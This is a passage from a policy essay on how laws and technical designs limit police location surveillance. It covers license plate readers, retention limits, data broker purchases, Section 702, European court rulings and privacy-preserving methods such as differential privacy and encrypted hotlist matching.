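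Police argue that states require license plates so that others can identify cars, that an officer may write down any plate on the street, and that two or three photographs a day leave nearly all of a driver's life unrecorded. *Chatrie* did not overrule *Knotts*, and it concerned records that could be used to track a phone into a house. A warrant rule would also deprive police of some useful leads, because they often look up a car to develop the probable cause a warrant requires.

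The drivers' best argument is that no officer could have written down the plates of everyone who passed 176 cameras and kept them in case one became interesting. Police could never before go back and watch where a driver had been. *Chatrie* also rejected the view that whether a search occurred depends on how much the records turn out to show. If the same reasoning applies on public roads, the number of photographs, eight in *Riley* and more than 50 in *Kyle*, does not matter.

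An appeals court would therefore first have to decide whether the Fourth Amendment can protect a history of movements made entirely on public roads. If it can, the court must choose between requiring a warrant for every lookup and requiring one only above a threshold. Requiring a warrant for every lookup is easy to apply but would cover even a single sighting. A threshold would exempt small searches but bring back the questions about time and density that Kerr raised in 2012.

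Either approach would have to deal with searches that begin without a plate number. After the Brown University shooting, police looked for a gray Nissan with Florida plates, and a search like that can return many innocent drivers' cars. A warrant for one known plate is easy to write, but a warrant for every gray Nissan would resemble the geofence warrant in *Chatrie*. The Supreme Court has not yet said how specific a geofence warrant must be.

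## Legal limits on collection, storage, searching and purchase

Appeals courts may need years to decide whether police must get a warrant to look up a car's location history. City councils and legislatures can act sooner, and many did in 2026. Some removed their cameras, while others shortened retention periods, restricted searches or barred agencies from buying data. European courts also limit what software may do with records that police lawfully hold.

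### Collection

By October 22, 2026, the Institute for Justice (2026) had listed 284 local governments that had canceled license plate reader contracts or let them lapse since the start of 2025. The list leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched vendors. Secure Justice, a digital rights nonprofit, counted more than 90 terminations of Flock contracts in August, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*.

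TechSpot (2026) quotes Flock's reply that new city partnerships had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one that year. Secure Justice had counted 165 cancellations in almost eight months. If all of these were nonrenewals, Flock would have signed about 1,650 new cities, a third of the 5,000 communities it says it serves. Flock may be counting only contracts that expired, which would exclude the many places on the Institute for Justice's list that ended theirs early.

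Local officials gave many reasons for cancelling. Rowan County, North Carolina, said it had better uses for the money. Hutto, Texas, objected that outside agencies searching its records did not have to follow its police department's policies. Richmond, Virginia, found the cameras "less useful" once other local governments had dropped theirs. Every town that leaves a shared network makes it less valuable to the others, so cancellations could speed up, just as each new member once made joining more attractive.

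Canceling a contract doesn't always stop the recording. Hughes (2026) reports in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* that some police departments unplugged or removed cameras themselves after Flock ignored their requests. The city of Newburgh, New York, ended its contract, but the neighboring town of Newburgh kept its cameras, which photograph city residents whenever they drive past.

Two Republican governors went further than most cities in restricting license plate readers. On August 28, Texas governor Greg Abbott stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, just before the Texas Tribune reported that one agency had secretly spent $30 million from a car insurance tax on them. Three days later, Florida's transportation department barred plate readers from state highways. Neither order prevents cities from using their own money to put cameras on their own streets, though several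 cities and sheriffs in both states later shut down their systems.

**Approval laws.** Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco require police to get elected officials' approval before acquiring surveillance equipment. El Paso adopted a similar rule for plate readers in September 2026, when its council shut down a 150-camera system. In Los Angeles, the police commission must now hear from the public and then vote on any new plate reader contract. The *Strike everything amendment to H.B. 2917* (2026), a stricter proposal that an Arizona State Senate committee approved in March, would require local voters to authorize plate reader networks.

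A law requiring official approval for surveillance programs prevents secret ones like Baltimore's flights in 2016, but officials can still approve such flights, as Baltimore did in 2020. Lee (2026) reports in *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* that the council in Mountain View, California, voted unanimously to end its contract after unauthorized access to the city's data, while Dunwoody, Georgia, kept its cameras.

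**Protected places.** Other rules allow the cameras, but not at certain places. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), in force since March 30, bars agencies from collecting plate data at schools, places of worship, courts, food banks, immigration offices and certain health clinics. The protected area covers only the building and adjacent parking lots that mainly serve it, so a camera at the nearest intersection is probably legal and would record most people who drive to the building. Connecticut has a narrower rule for clinics that provide gender-affirming care and organizations that serve immigrants. To get the protection, they must first report their location to the state's police standards council, which puts them on a government list.

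More than a dozen states, including Florida and Virginia, require police to get a warrant before gathering evidence with a drone, with exceptions for emergencies. These laws generally apply only to unmanned aircraft, so they would not cover a piloted Cessna like Baltimore's.

**Face recognition.** In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's officers had since asked other departments to run at least five searches for them. Few laws limit private owners such as the nonprofit in New Orleans. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and Amazon did not offer Ring's face recognition there.

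### Live face recognition in the European Union

The European Union has a common rule for most of its 27 member states. Denmark is exempt and Ireland partly exempt, because both have opt-outs from EU rules on police and justice cooperation. Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except for three purposes:

- to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
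- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a foreseeable terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in a listed crime, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police may look only for specific people, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first but must apply for approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law to permit them, so the ban is complete in the other countries it binds. London's practice of checking everyone who passes a van against a long watchlist would be hard to justify under these rules.

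Police can avoid the AI Act's ban on live identification by recording a crowd and searching the footage later. To prevent this, the Act counts short delays as live use, but it does not define "short". A weaker rule for recorded footage does not yet apply. It will let police ask for approval up to 48 hours after a search and will not require approval for the first attempt to identify a suspect. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police identify participants by face recognition. Critics said this violated the Act, but police who compare photographs after a march can argue that they are not identifying anyone live. The Act also exempts national security.

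The AI Act also bans building face recognition databases by collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Even a company with legal access to a city's stored video could not lawfully turn it into a searchable gallery of residents that way.

### Storage

A deletion rule limits how far back police can look. When Washington's bill reached the governor, Government Technology counted at least 23 other states that had regulated plate readers since 2007, but their limits vary widely. The table gives the maximum time police may keep an ordinary plate record in seven states. Oregon's figure comes from the American Immigration Council and IRIS's *Oregon Regulates Automatic License Plate Reader Data*, Kentucky's from BillTrack50 (2026) and Arkansas's from Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states* (2025).

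| State | Retention limit |
|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes |
| Virginia | 21 days |
| Washington | 21 days |
| Connecticut | 21 days |
| Oregon | 30 days |
| Kentucky | 90 days |
| Arkansas | 150 days |

New Hampshire lets police use plate readers to spot wanted vehicles as they pass, but not to build a history of where cars have been. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, the device compares each plate with lists of wanted vehicles. Unless a match leads to an arrest, a citation or a similar outcome, the system must erase the record within three minutes and may not send it anywhere. At any moment such a system holds about one ten-thousandth as many records as one with a 21-day limit (3 minutes ÷ 30,240 minutes). The rule was due to expire on January 1, 2027, but the New Hampshire General Court's *An Act relative to the use of number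 plate scanning devices* (2026) canceled the repeal.

Such a short limit makes some crimes harder to solve. Under New Hampshire's rule, police could not have looked back at the gray Nissan's 14 trips past Providence's cameras. A 21-day limit would have allowed that search, because the useful sightings were less than three weeks old. Legislators choosing a limit have little to guide them beyond individual cases like this. Land Line reports that Virginia's governor asked for 30 days instead of 21, and the House of Delegates refused by 47 to 46. Flock has promised new customers a default of seven days, which is shorter than every limit in the table except New Hampshire's.

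All of these states allow exceptions, mostly for evidence. In Connecticut, a supervisor must approve keeping a record for an active investigation, according to *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (Chen, 2026), a report for the state legislature. If the case ends in a prison sentence, police may keep the record until the last person convicted is released. Agencies may also keep records that might be needed to prove that a future offense is a repeat offense with a higher penalty. An agency that read this exception broadly could keep many records, since nobody knows in advance who will offend again.

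The law leaves a larger gap for private collectors. Companies with cameras on tow trucks and repossession cars have no general duty to delete the plate data they collect, and police in most states can pay to search it. Arkansas requires businesses and landowners who use plate cameras to delete the data after 60 days. Washington goes further by requiring its agencies to get a warrant for any plate data that a private company holds.

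### Searching and sharing

Virginia, Washington and Connecticut let police search their own plate records without a warrant, but an officer needs a reason. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* allows a search for a criminal investigation only if police reasonably suspect that someone committed a crime. Officers may also search for missing people and victims of trafficking. The driver need not be a suspect, so police investigating a robbery may look up every car that was nearby. A deputy in Tulsa noticed Melisa Kyle's car only because it had a California plate, which would not justify a search under Virginia's law.

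The officer must enter the purpose, the type of offense and any case number. "La la la la", which one Norfolk officer typed repeatedly, would not meet this requirement. Virginia departments must audit their searches every 30 days, and Washington departments once a year. Deliberate misuse of the system is a crime in both states, so prosecutors there have the charge that Idaho's attorney general said he lacked. An officer could still enter a real case number and search for an ex-wife's car without being caught, unless an auditor compares the plate with the case file.

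Courts can also refuse evidence from illegal searches. If police in Washington knowingly violate the limits on use, nobody may use the resulting information in court without permission from the person whose rights the police violated. Virginia bars only the state from using such evidence, so a defendant may still use it.

To guard against false alerts, New Hampshire, Virginia and Washington also bar police from stopping a car because of an alert alone. In New Hampshire and Washington, an officer without other grounds must check the plate by eye and confirm through another source that it is on a list. Checking by eye would catch a misread like the one that led police to hold Brandon Upchurch at gunpoint in Toledo. It would not help a driver whose recovered car is still on the stolen list, because the plate does match the list. Virginia and Washington require police to update their lists at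 least daily, but an update removes a car only if someone has reported its recovery.

**Sharing out of state and with immigration authorities.** Among these states' laws, Connecticut's has the most detailed sharing rules. It took effect on October 1, 2026. Connecticut police may share plate data with agencies in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island that promise in writing not to use it for immigration enforcement, or for prosecutions over reproductive or gender-affirming care that is legal in Connecticut. Any other outside agency, including a federal one, needs a warrant, except to check a possible match on the federal terrorist watchlist. A Connecticut agency may join a national network only if every participant signs a similar promise.

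If an outside agency breaks its promise, Connecticut's police standards council must order every department in the state to stop sharing data with it. That would hurt a neighboring force that needs the data, but the penalty applies only if Connecticut discovers the violation.

Washington's rules focus more on software settings. Agencies may give direct access only to authorized agencies in the state. Vendors must switch off other sharing by default and may not change the settings without the agency's knowledge or consent. So a county there could not unknowingly open its records to the whole country, as Ventura County, California, did for months. A vendor that breaks these rules is liable under the state's consumer protection law. *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (Nanguneri, 2026) reports that Oregon residents can sue companies that sell plate data or use it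 improperly.

WHRO's *Fed's hidden immigration weapon* (2025) found that at least five Virginia counties had shared plate data with federal authorities for immigration enforcement despite prohibitions. The report came out two days after the new statute took effect, so it shows only that the earlier rules had failed. Local officers can also search on a federal agent's behalf, as some did in Denver. Connecticut forbids both conducting and assisting with such searches, but the logs would contain only the local officer's name and whatever reason the officer entered.

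States cannot prevent federal courts from ordering disclosure. Connecticut requires vendor contracts to forbid disclosing license plate data in response to a grand jury subpoena alone, but vendors may obey a court order. A federal prosecutor could therefore ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. That adds a step and a written record, neither of which is required for a nationwide search in Flock's software.

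### Buying data instead of demanding it

The Fourth Amendment limits the government, not private companies such as data brokers. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* that police conduct a search when they order a phone company or Google to disclose location records. An agency that buys similar records from a broker doesn't compel anyone to disclose them. Federal agencies have relied on this difference to buy location data without a warrant, and critics call the gap the data broker loophole. Resch writes that it makes access depend on whether an agency has the money instead of whether it has probable cause.

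*Chatrie* does not settle whether buying location data is a search, because Google disclosed the records under a warrant. Parts of the opinion do support phone owners' argument that it is. The Court held that even two hours of location records are protected, and brokers sell months of them. The list Google first gave police contained no names, and neither do most brokers' records. The Court also refused to treat a tap on Google's prompt as giving up privacy, and app users in the Gravy Analytics case, who saw a screen promising "some cash", were told even less about where their data would go.

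The case for letting police buy phone data from brokers is that courts have long let them use what a private party gives them willingly, and that anyone with enough money can buy much of the same data. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology compares such a purchase to paying a landlord $100 for a tenant's key. The comparison holds only if the phone's owner has a claim to the data like a tenant's claim to a home. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord cannot consent to a search on a tenant's behalf, but it has never decided who can consent for the person in a broker's file. Resch found no court that had ruled squarely on police purchases of this data. One obstacle is that defendants often don't learn that police used purchased data, so they cannot challenge it.

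The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would require law enforcement and intelligence agencies to get a court order for data that they now buy from brokers. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that it would deprive the government of information without giving Americans more privacy, because foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same data.

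That argument is now weaker for foreign buyers. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars companies from selling China, Russia and several other countries the precise locations of more than 1,000 American devices. Private buyers in the United States can still buy such data, but they do not have the power to arrest people.

In 2025 Montana became the first state to bar its own agencies from buying location records and other sensitive electronic data. The law, in force since October 1 of that year, still lets them get such data with a warrant, a court-approved subpoena or the owner's consent. It does not bind federal agencies, the largest known buyers.

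**Bans on selling location.** Maryland and Oregon ban companies from selling precise location data, even with the person's consent, and define "precise" as locating someone within 1,750 feet. A circle of that radius covers about 0.9 square kilometers, so a company could escape the ban by rounding each position to a slightly larger area. The rounded data would no longer show which clinic someone visited, but it would often still identify whose record it was. In the phone records that Farzanehfar and colleagues studied, a few points at about that resolution singled out nearly everyone. In March 2026, Oregon also restricted data brokers' sales for immigration enforcement.

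California residents can use a single request to ask all of the more than 500 data brokers registered in the state to delete their data. Since August 2026, these brokers have had to check a state website every 45 days and delete the data of anyone who has asked. Residents do not have to find each broker themselves, but the system does not reach companies that fail to register or help people who never ask.

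The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against individual sellers under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. In 2024 it barred X-Mode Social, a location broker, from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics, churches and shelters. Its order against Gravy Analytics and Venntel, final since January 2025, bans similar sales and requires the companies to delete much of their old data. However, that ban has exceptions for law enforcement and national security, the purposes for which Venntel's customers bought the data. Each order binds only the companies it names, so a competitor can keep selling until the FTC brings a case against it too.

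### The lapse of Section 702

Reformers also tried to close the data broker loophole through a bill that Congress usually treats as essential, the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 let intelligence agencies order US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies had 349,823 such targets in 2025. The collection also includes messages between a target and an American, and the FBI can search for those without a warrant.

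Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. A bipartisan group introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would also have required warrants to buy Americans' sensitive data. Congress passed short extensions, then let Section 702 lapse on June 12 without enacting any reform. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse in Democratic support for renewal partly to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily.

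Collection continued anyway. In March a special court had approved the program's procedures for a year, until about March 17, 2027. In November intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law, warning of danger to people in the United States and troops abroad. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702.

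The two sides also disagree about whether the FBI has already reformed itself. Its searches for Americans' communications fell 95%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, and Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures into law that year. In 2025 the number rose 34%, to 7,413, which the government called a slight increase. Senator Ron Wyden and more than 25 civil society groups want a court to approve these searches, and the groups also want the purchase loophole closed.

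The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, are pushing to renew the law before the new Congress meets. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to add the renewal to the annual defense bill. If the law is renewed without amendments, purchases will remain unrestricted. They would also remain unrestricted if it lapsed completely, because an agency does not need Section 702 to buy data from a broker.

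### Automated analysis as a separate intrusion

American law mostly regulates how officials get records, and to some extent how long they keep them and who may open them. Once an agency lawfully holds the records, few rules limit what its software may infer from them. European courts treat the analysis as a new intrusion that needs its own justification.

In 2008, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that scanning a license plate does not affect the driver if the police find nothing and the system deletes the record immediately. The court reversed itself in December 2018, in a case brought by a Bavarian driver whose route took him past the cameras. Bavaria's police had been scanning about eight million plates a month.

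The court reasoned that the police deliberately check every car to find the few they are looking for, so even a scan without a match is part of the search. It tests whether the driver is wanted, and people should be able to travel without the state recording them at will or making them feel watched. The scan therefore interferes with informational self-determination, the German constitutional right to decide how others use one's personal data.

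An interference can be legal, but the police must have a weighty purpose and a reason to scan at a particular place and time, and must delete nonmatches at once. The court struck down parts of Bavaria's law and, in a companion ruling, parts of the laws of Hesse and Baden-Württemberg. New Hampshire's three-minute system would count as an interference in Germany, but a legislature could probably justify it. In the United States, under *Knotts*, a single scan on a public road is not a search, so it needs no justification.

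The Constitutional Court applied the same approach to data platforms in February 2023. Police in Hesse used a system built on Palantir's Gotham that joined their own databases, and Hamburg had passed a law allowing similar software. The court treated using data for a purpose other than the one police collected it for as one intrusion, and the analysis itself as another, because software that connects many records can produce new knowledge and come close to a full profile of a person.

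The court held that the seriousness of the second intrusion depends on how much data the software may use, what kind of data it is and how the software works. Self-learning software makes the intrusion more serious. Police may run the most intrusive analyses only when there is a sufficiently concrete danger to something as important as life or liberty. If a legislature limits the data and the methods, police may use the software for lesser dangers. The court voided Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

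German police still use Palantir's software despite the ruling. Hesse rewrote its law and kept the system, Bavaria uses its own version, and Baden-Württemberg's parliament approved the software in late 2025. The Society for Civil Rights, a German litigation group, filed a constitutional complaint against Bavaria's law in July 2025, arguing that it allows police to analyze data about people who have done nothing suspicious. The judgment did force legislatures to specify which data the software may search and for what purposes. No American federal law requires this for ICE's use of Palantir.

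In 2022, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, limited automated checks of the passenger records that airlines send to governments. It held that authorities may not screen travelers with self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human review. It also ruled that they may not keep every passenger's records for five years, and set a six-month limit for people who raise no suspicion.

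### *Glukhin v. Russia*

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases from the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, first ruled on police use of face recognition in July 2023, in the case of Nikolay Glukhin. In August 2019 Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 rubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration.

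Russia did not explain how police had found Glukhin so quickly, and its law did not require them to record their use of face recognition. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they must have used it, first to identify him from pictures and then to find him in the metro. It held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, reasoning that live face recognition requires the strongest justification and that his offense was minor and endangered nobody.

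The judgment doesn't ban face recognition, and it leaves open which crimes are serious enough to justify it. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, so the ruling had little effect in Moscow. It influences other members, including the United Kingdom, which the EU's AI Act does not bind. The treatment of missing evidence may matter most in future cases, because police who keep no record of a search cannot use the lack of a record to defeat a complaint.

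### Comparing the two approaches

Suppose again that an agency buys a month of phone locations and has an AI agent profile everyone who visited both a military base and a certain consulate. Under American law, the main question is whether buying the data was a search. If it wasn't, the agency may analyze the data as often as it likes, subject mainly to its own policies. German police would need a law that authorized the analysis, limited the data and named a danger serious enough to justify it, even if they bought the data legally. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over purchased data would be easier to settle under the German approach, because nobody would have to decide whether the analysis was "surveillance" before limiting it.

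The European approach also has drawbacks. Courts must judge whether each use is proportionate, so their rulings are hard to predict, and they face line-drawing problems like those Kerr found in the mosaic theory. German judges weigh whether to admit illegally obtained evidence, while American judges exclude it unless an exception applies, so the American rule can protect a defendant better once a court finds a violation. Intelligence services are largely outside EU law.

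American legislators have occasionally adopted the European idea without naming it. Washington's new law generally does not cover video from police body cameras or dashboard cameras. But once software makes that video searchable by plate, person or vehicle in order to track someone, the law treats it as plate reader data and the 21-day limit applies.

### Public records and evidence for the defense

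Deletion protects drivers, but it also destroys information that they, reporters and defendants may need. In November 2025 a judge in Skagit County, Washington, ruled that images from two cities' Flock cameras were public records that anyone could request, even though the company stored them. Several cities switched off their cameras. Public access would have helped residents learn how much the system recorded, but it would also have let a stalker request pictures of a former partner's car.

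Washington's legislature exempted license plate data from the public records law. The AWC (2026), an association of the state's cities, points out that the exemption does not cover audit trails, the logs of who searched and why. Connecticut made a similar choice. Virginia closed both the data and the logs to the public, but each department must publish yearly totals, including the number of unauthorized uses it identified and the race of drivers it stopped after alerts.

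Releasing the search logs but not the images is the better compromise, since the logs show what police did, while the images mostly show what drivers did. But the logs also contain plate numbers. Washington requires agencies to partly redact the numbers before release, which protects the people officers searched for but makes it harder for those people to find themselves on a site like Have I Been Flocked. Connecticut lets owners request the records of their own cars, but everyone who owns or regularly uses a car must join the request, so an abusive husband can't use the law to track his wife in the car they share.

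Deleting sightings may erase evidence that supports a defendant's alibi. Suppose police arrest a man 30 days after a robbery and he says he was driving across town at the time. If a camera there photographed his car, a 21-day deletion limit would have erased the record nine days before his arrest. Police could have saved it, but they had no reason to preserve sightings of someone they did not yet suspect. The Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) that losing potentially useful evidence violates a defendant's rights only if police acted in bad faith, and an agency that follows a deletion law has not acted in bad faith.

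Keeping everyone's movements on file longer would save some alibis, but the states have mostly chosen to preserve records once a case exists. Virginia departments must keep data that is part of an investigation or prosecution until the last appeal ends, and must share it with the defense when a court's rules or orders require it. Kentucky extends its 90-day limit when someone gives notice that evidence must be preserved. These rules help only people who know in time that they need the records. In a state with a 21-day limit, a defense lawyer has to request them within three weeks of the crime, often before the client has been charged.

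## Technical limits

A deletion deadline protects drivers only if agencies obey it, and a ban on private searches works only if someone checks the logs. Engineers have proposed designs that make some searches impossible or difficult, whatever the user intends. Each design restores practical obscurity by making at least one of the five steps harder: collecting, storing, searching, linking and drawing conclusions.

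### Keeping data on the device

Google could answer geofence warrants because it kept every user's Location History in one database. Google (2026) told the Supreme Court in a brief that by July 2025 it had deleted those records or moved them to users' phones, and that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Users can store an encrypted backup that Google cannot read.

The phone still records where its owner goes, and police can get a warrant to search a suspect's phone. But they can no longer start with a place and find out who was there, because they would have to search phones one at a time without knowing whose to seize.

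Before the change, users depended on Google's lawyers to resist broad warrants. The company objected to more than 3,000, and in over 2,500 cases police never replied. Resch's *Beyond Geofence Warrants* describes a warrant that covered 489 acres of Albuquerque and would have exposed more than 3,000 people, over a thousand of them at a funeral. The government withdrew it after Google went to court.

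On-device storage does not protect data that is also stored elsewhere. Police can still ask phone companies for every phone that used a tower, and agencies can buy locations from the advertising industry. Google may also have kept data that police asked it to preserve before the move to on-device storage. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Location Data Move Will Reshape Geofence Warrant Use* (2023) points out that Google's terms still let it collect locations through searches and other apps after a user turns Location History off. *Google's Location Data Policy Update*, from the privacy group EPIC, objects that users have only Google's promise to rely on, and that Google did not keep the promises it made about location data in 2022.

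A government could also require phones to search their own data. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) examines software that scans people's devices for illegal material. It concludes that such software puts every user at risk, even if it stays dormant until a judge issues a warrant, because others can exploit it. The same would be true of a tool that checked each phone's location record against a geofence.

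### Discarding at the camera

A license plate reader can compare each plate with a hotlist and immediately delete the record if there is no match. Police still get alerts but don't accumulate a history of everyone else's movements.

According to the lawsuit that Reason describes, San Jose's cameras took about 360 million images in 2024, and about 0.25% matched a hotlist. Immediately deleting the images that didn't match would have removed about 359 million and kept about 900,000.

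New Hampshire's three-minute rule is the closest thing to a working example, but the New Hampshire General Court's *Number Plate Scanning Device* defines plate readers as devices mounted on a vehicle and operated by an officer, so the state's experience shows little about a dense network of fixed cameras. The rule also prevents police from searching past records, as police did after the Brown University shooting.

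A policy of deleting records at the camera is also easy to reverse. The New Hampshire General Court's *SB428* (2024) proposed extending the retention limit from three minutes to 180 days, which would have let police keep 86,400 times as many records. If only software enforces deletion, an update can extend the limit without a vote. Police can also add plates to the hotlist, and each addition lets the reader track that car again.

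EFF argues that no configuration of a plate reader network removes the risk, because mass surveillance is itself the harm. It defines that harm as collecting and retaining location data on every driver, so its objection is strong against a network that keeps records for 30 days but weaker against a camera that keeps only matches.

### Lower resolution

In images from Baltimore's surveillance planes, a person was only about one pixel, but analysts could still follow that person from one picture to the next. The planes took one picture a second, and each pixel covered 56 centimeters of ground. A person walks about 1.4 meters in a second, so the person's dot moved two or three pixels between pictures. On most streets nobody else was that close, so analysts could tell which dot was the same person.

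Low-resolution aerial imagery shows a person as a dot, which hides their identity only until they pass a better camera. If 30 people a minute walk past a street camera, one passes every two seconds on average. The aerial track gives the time the person passed to within a second, so usually only one or two people match. If two people match at the first camera and two at the next, the person who appears at both is probably the right one.

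Pictures would have to be much coarser to hide people from a tracker. With pixels five meters wide, a person seen from above would cover about 2% of a pixel and would usually disappear into the background, but a car would still cover about a third of one. Pixels 30 meters wide would hide most cars as well, but they would also make the pictures useless for investigating a shooting. Any resolution that lets analysts follow a suspect also lets them follow everyone else of the same size.

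### Removing names and coarsening

A phone's home and work locations are often enough to recover its owner's name, even after a company has replaced the names in its location data with numbers. Companies often describe such data as anonymous.

Coarsening the records helps little. By de Montjoye and colleagues' rule, records must be made about 1,000 times coarser to halve the share of people who are unique in the data. Starting from squares one kilometer wide and one-hour periods, that could mean squares ten kilometers wide and ten-hour periods. A transport planner could then no longer tell a morning commute from an afternoon one, yet about half of the people who had been unique would still be.

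Totals published in place of individual traces can still reveal information about people. If a village clinic usually reports 12 visitors on Tuesdays but 11 in the week when one resident is abroad, a neighbor can guess that the resident is a regular visitor. *What Does The Crowd Say About You?* (2017) tested this on two real datasets and found that raw totals improved an observer's guesses about where individuals go.

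### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published statistic changes little whether or not one person's data is included. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only by one person, and let *M* be the procedure that produces the statistic. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

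In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, including a person's data can make any result at most e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as likely. An observer who is 50% sure that someone is in the data can therefore become at most 62% sure after seeing the result.

The Laplace mechanism achieves this for counts by adding random noise. If one person can change the count by at most Δ, the noise *x* has the probability density

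p(*x*) = (ε / 2Δ) × e^(−ε|*x*| / Δ)

and a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε. The density falls by the same factor for each step away from zero, so shifting the true count by one changes the probability of any published number by at most e^ε.

In a count of the phones in a city square between noon and 1 p.m., each person adds at most 1, so at ε = 0.5 the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 and stays within 6 of zero about 95% of the time. This noise can hide one person's presence, but it changes a count of 4,000 by less than 0.2% in nearly all cases. It would make a count of 3 meaningless, as intended, because small counts reveal the most.

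The guarantee of differential privacy weakens with each release. Under basic composition, the total privacy loss, ε, is the sum of the losses from each release. A month of hourly counts of people in a public square is 720 releases. If each has an ε of 0.5, a resident who never leaves the square has a total ε of 360. The definition then allows a result to be e^360 times as likely with that person's data as without it, which is no protection. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it is still far too high to be useful.

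Spreading a total ε of 0.5 over all 720 releases would raise the standard deviation to about 2,000, half of the 4,000 people in the square. It is better to limit the number of hours in which each person is counted. With a limit of ten hours a month, one person changes the counts by at most ten in total, and the standard deviation is about 28. The counts would leave out many visits, but *Towards Standardized Mobility Reports with User-Level Privacy* (2022) found that even a strong limit changes the geographic pattern only slightly while greatly reducing the error from noise.

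*Releasing Large-Scale Human Mobility Histograms with Differential Privacy* (Bian, Cheu et al., 2024) describes how Google uses differential privacy to produce travel statistics for about 50,000 regions, which are used to estimate carbon emissions. The statistics have an ε of about 2. At that value, an observer who starts with even odds could in the worst case become 88% sure that a given person's data was included, so the formal protection is much weaker than at an ε of 0.5.

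The meaning of an ε value also depends on what is being protected. *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (2023) distinguishes protecting a trip from protecting a person. If a publisher protects each trip at ε = 0.5, the total ε for someone who makes 60 trips is 30.

Differential privacy suits statistics because they are meant to describe groups, but it cannot support a search for one person. If police ask whether a certain car was near a bank on Tuesday, the true answer is 0 or 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 makes the reply useless. Any system that answered reliably would break the guarantee, since its answer would depend on one person's data.

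Adding noise to each point in a person's trace has a similar problem. *Accurate and Efficient Trajectory-based Contact Tracing with Secure Computation and Geo-Indistinguishability* (2023) divides a person's total privacy budget equally among the locations reported. If the budget allows an average error of 100 meters for one location, reporting 50 locations would raise the average error to five kilometers. The method also doesn't protect the original records, which the data holder can still search if it collects them centrally.

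### Encryption that enforces a warrant

Unlike noise, encryption can allow some searches and block others. In *Towards real-time privacy-preserving video surveillance*, Bentafat, Rathore and Bakiras (2021) built a system that checks license plates against a hotlist without revealing the list to the plate reader or any information about unlisted cars to the police.

Police encrypt the hotlist with their own key and send it to every camera. The encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the camera can compare each passing car's plate with every entry without decrypting the list. The camera disguises and shuffles the results and sends them to the police server. The server can decrypt them, but this reveals only whether one is a match. If so, a second exchange reveals the entry and, optionally, the picture.

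With 3,000 plates on the list, each check took 232 milliseconds at the camera and 75 at the server, and sent 375 kilobytes. An earlier system needed seven seconds for 2,500 entries. At a Flock camera's average of 5,300 reads a day, the prototype would send about 60 gigabytes a month, which is a lot for a cellular link. If the computing time grows in proportion to the list, 300,000 plates would take the camera about 23 seconds per car, while a car passes every 16 seconds on average. The prototype therefore suits a short list of serious cases better than a national list of stolen cars.

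Bentafat and colleagues acknowledge that no encryption can stop police from putting an innocent person on the list. A judge or another agency would have to approve the entries.

**Splitting the key.** Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, address the searches that resemble a geofence. Their example is a series of robberies in which the FBI got records of about 150,000 phones near three banks and found one phone that had been at all three at the right times. In their version, several agencies must cooperate to get the same answer:

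1. A repository holds the phone numbers in encrypted form, locked with the keys of all the agencies, so none can read them alone.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a temporary one that always turns the same number into the same code.
3. The agencies compare the coded lists and find the codes that appear in all of them.
4. If there are only a few, the agencies decrypt those and nothing else. If there are too many, any one agency can delete its temporary key and stop the search.

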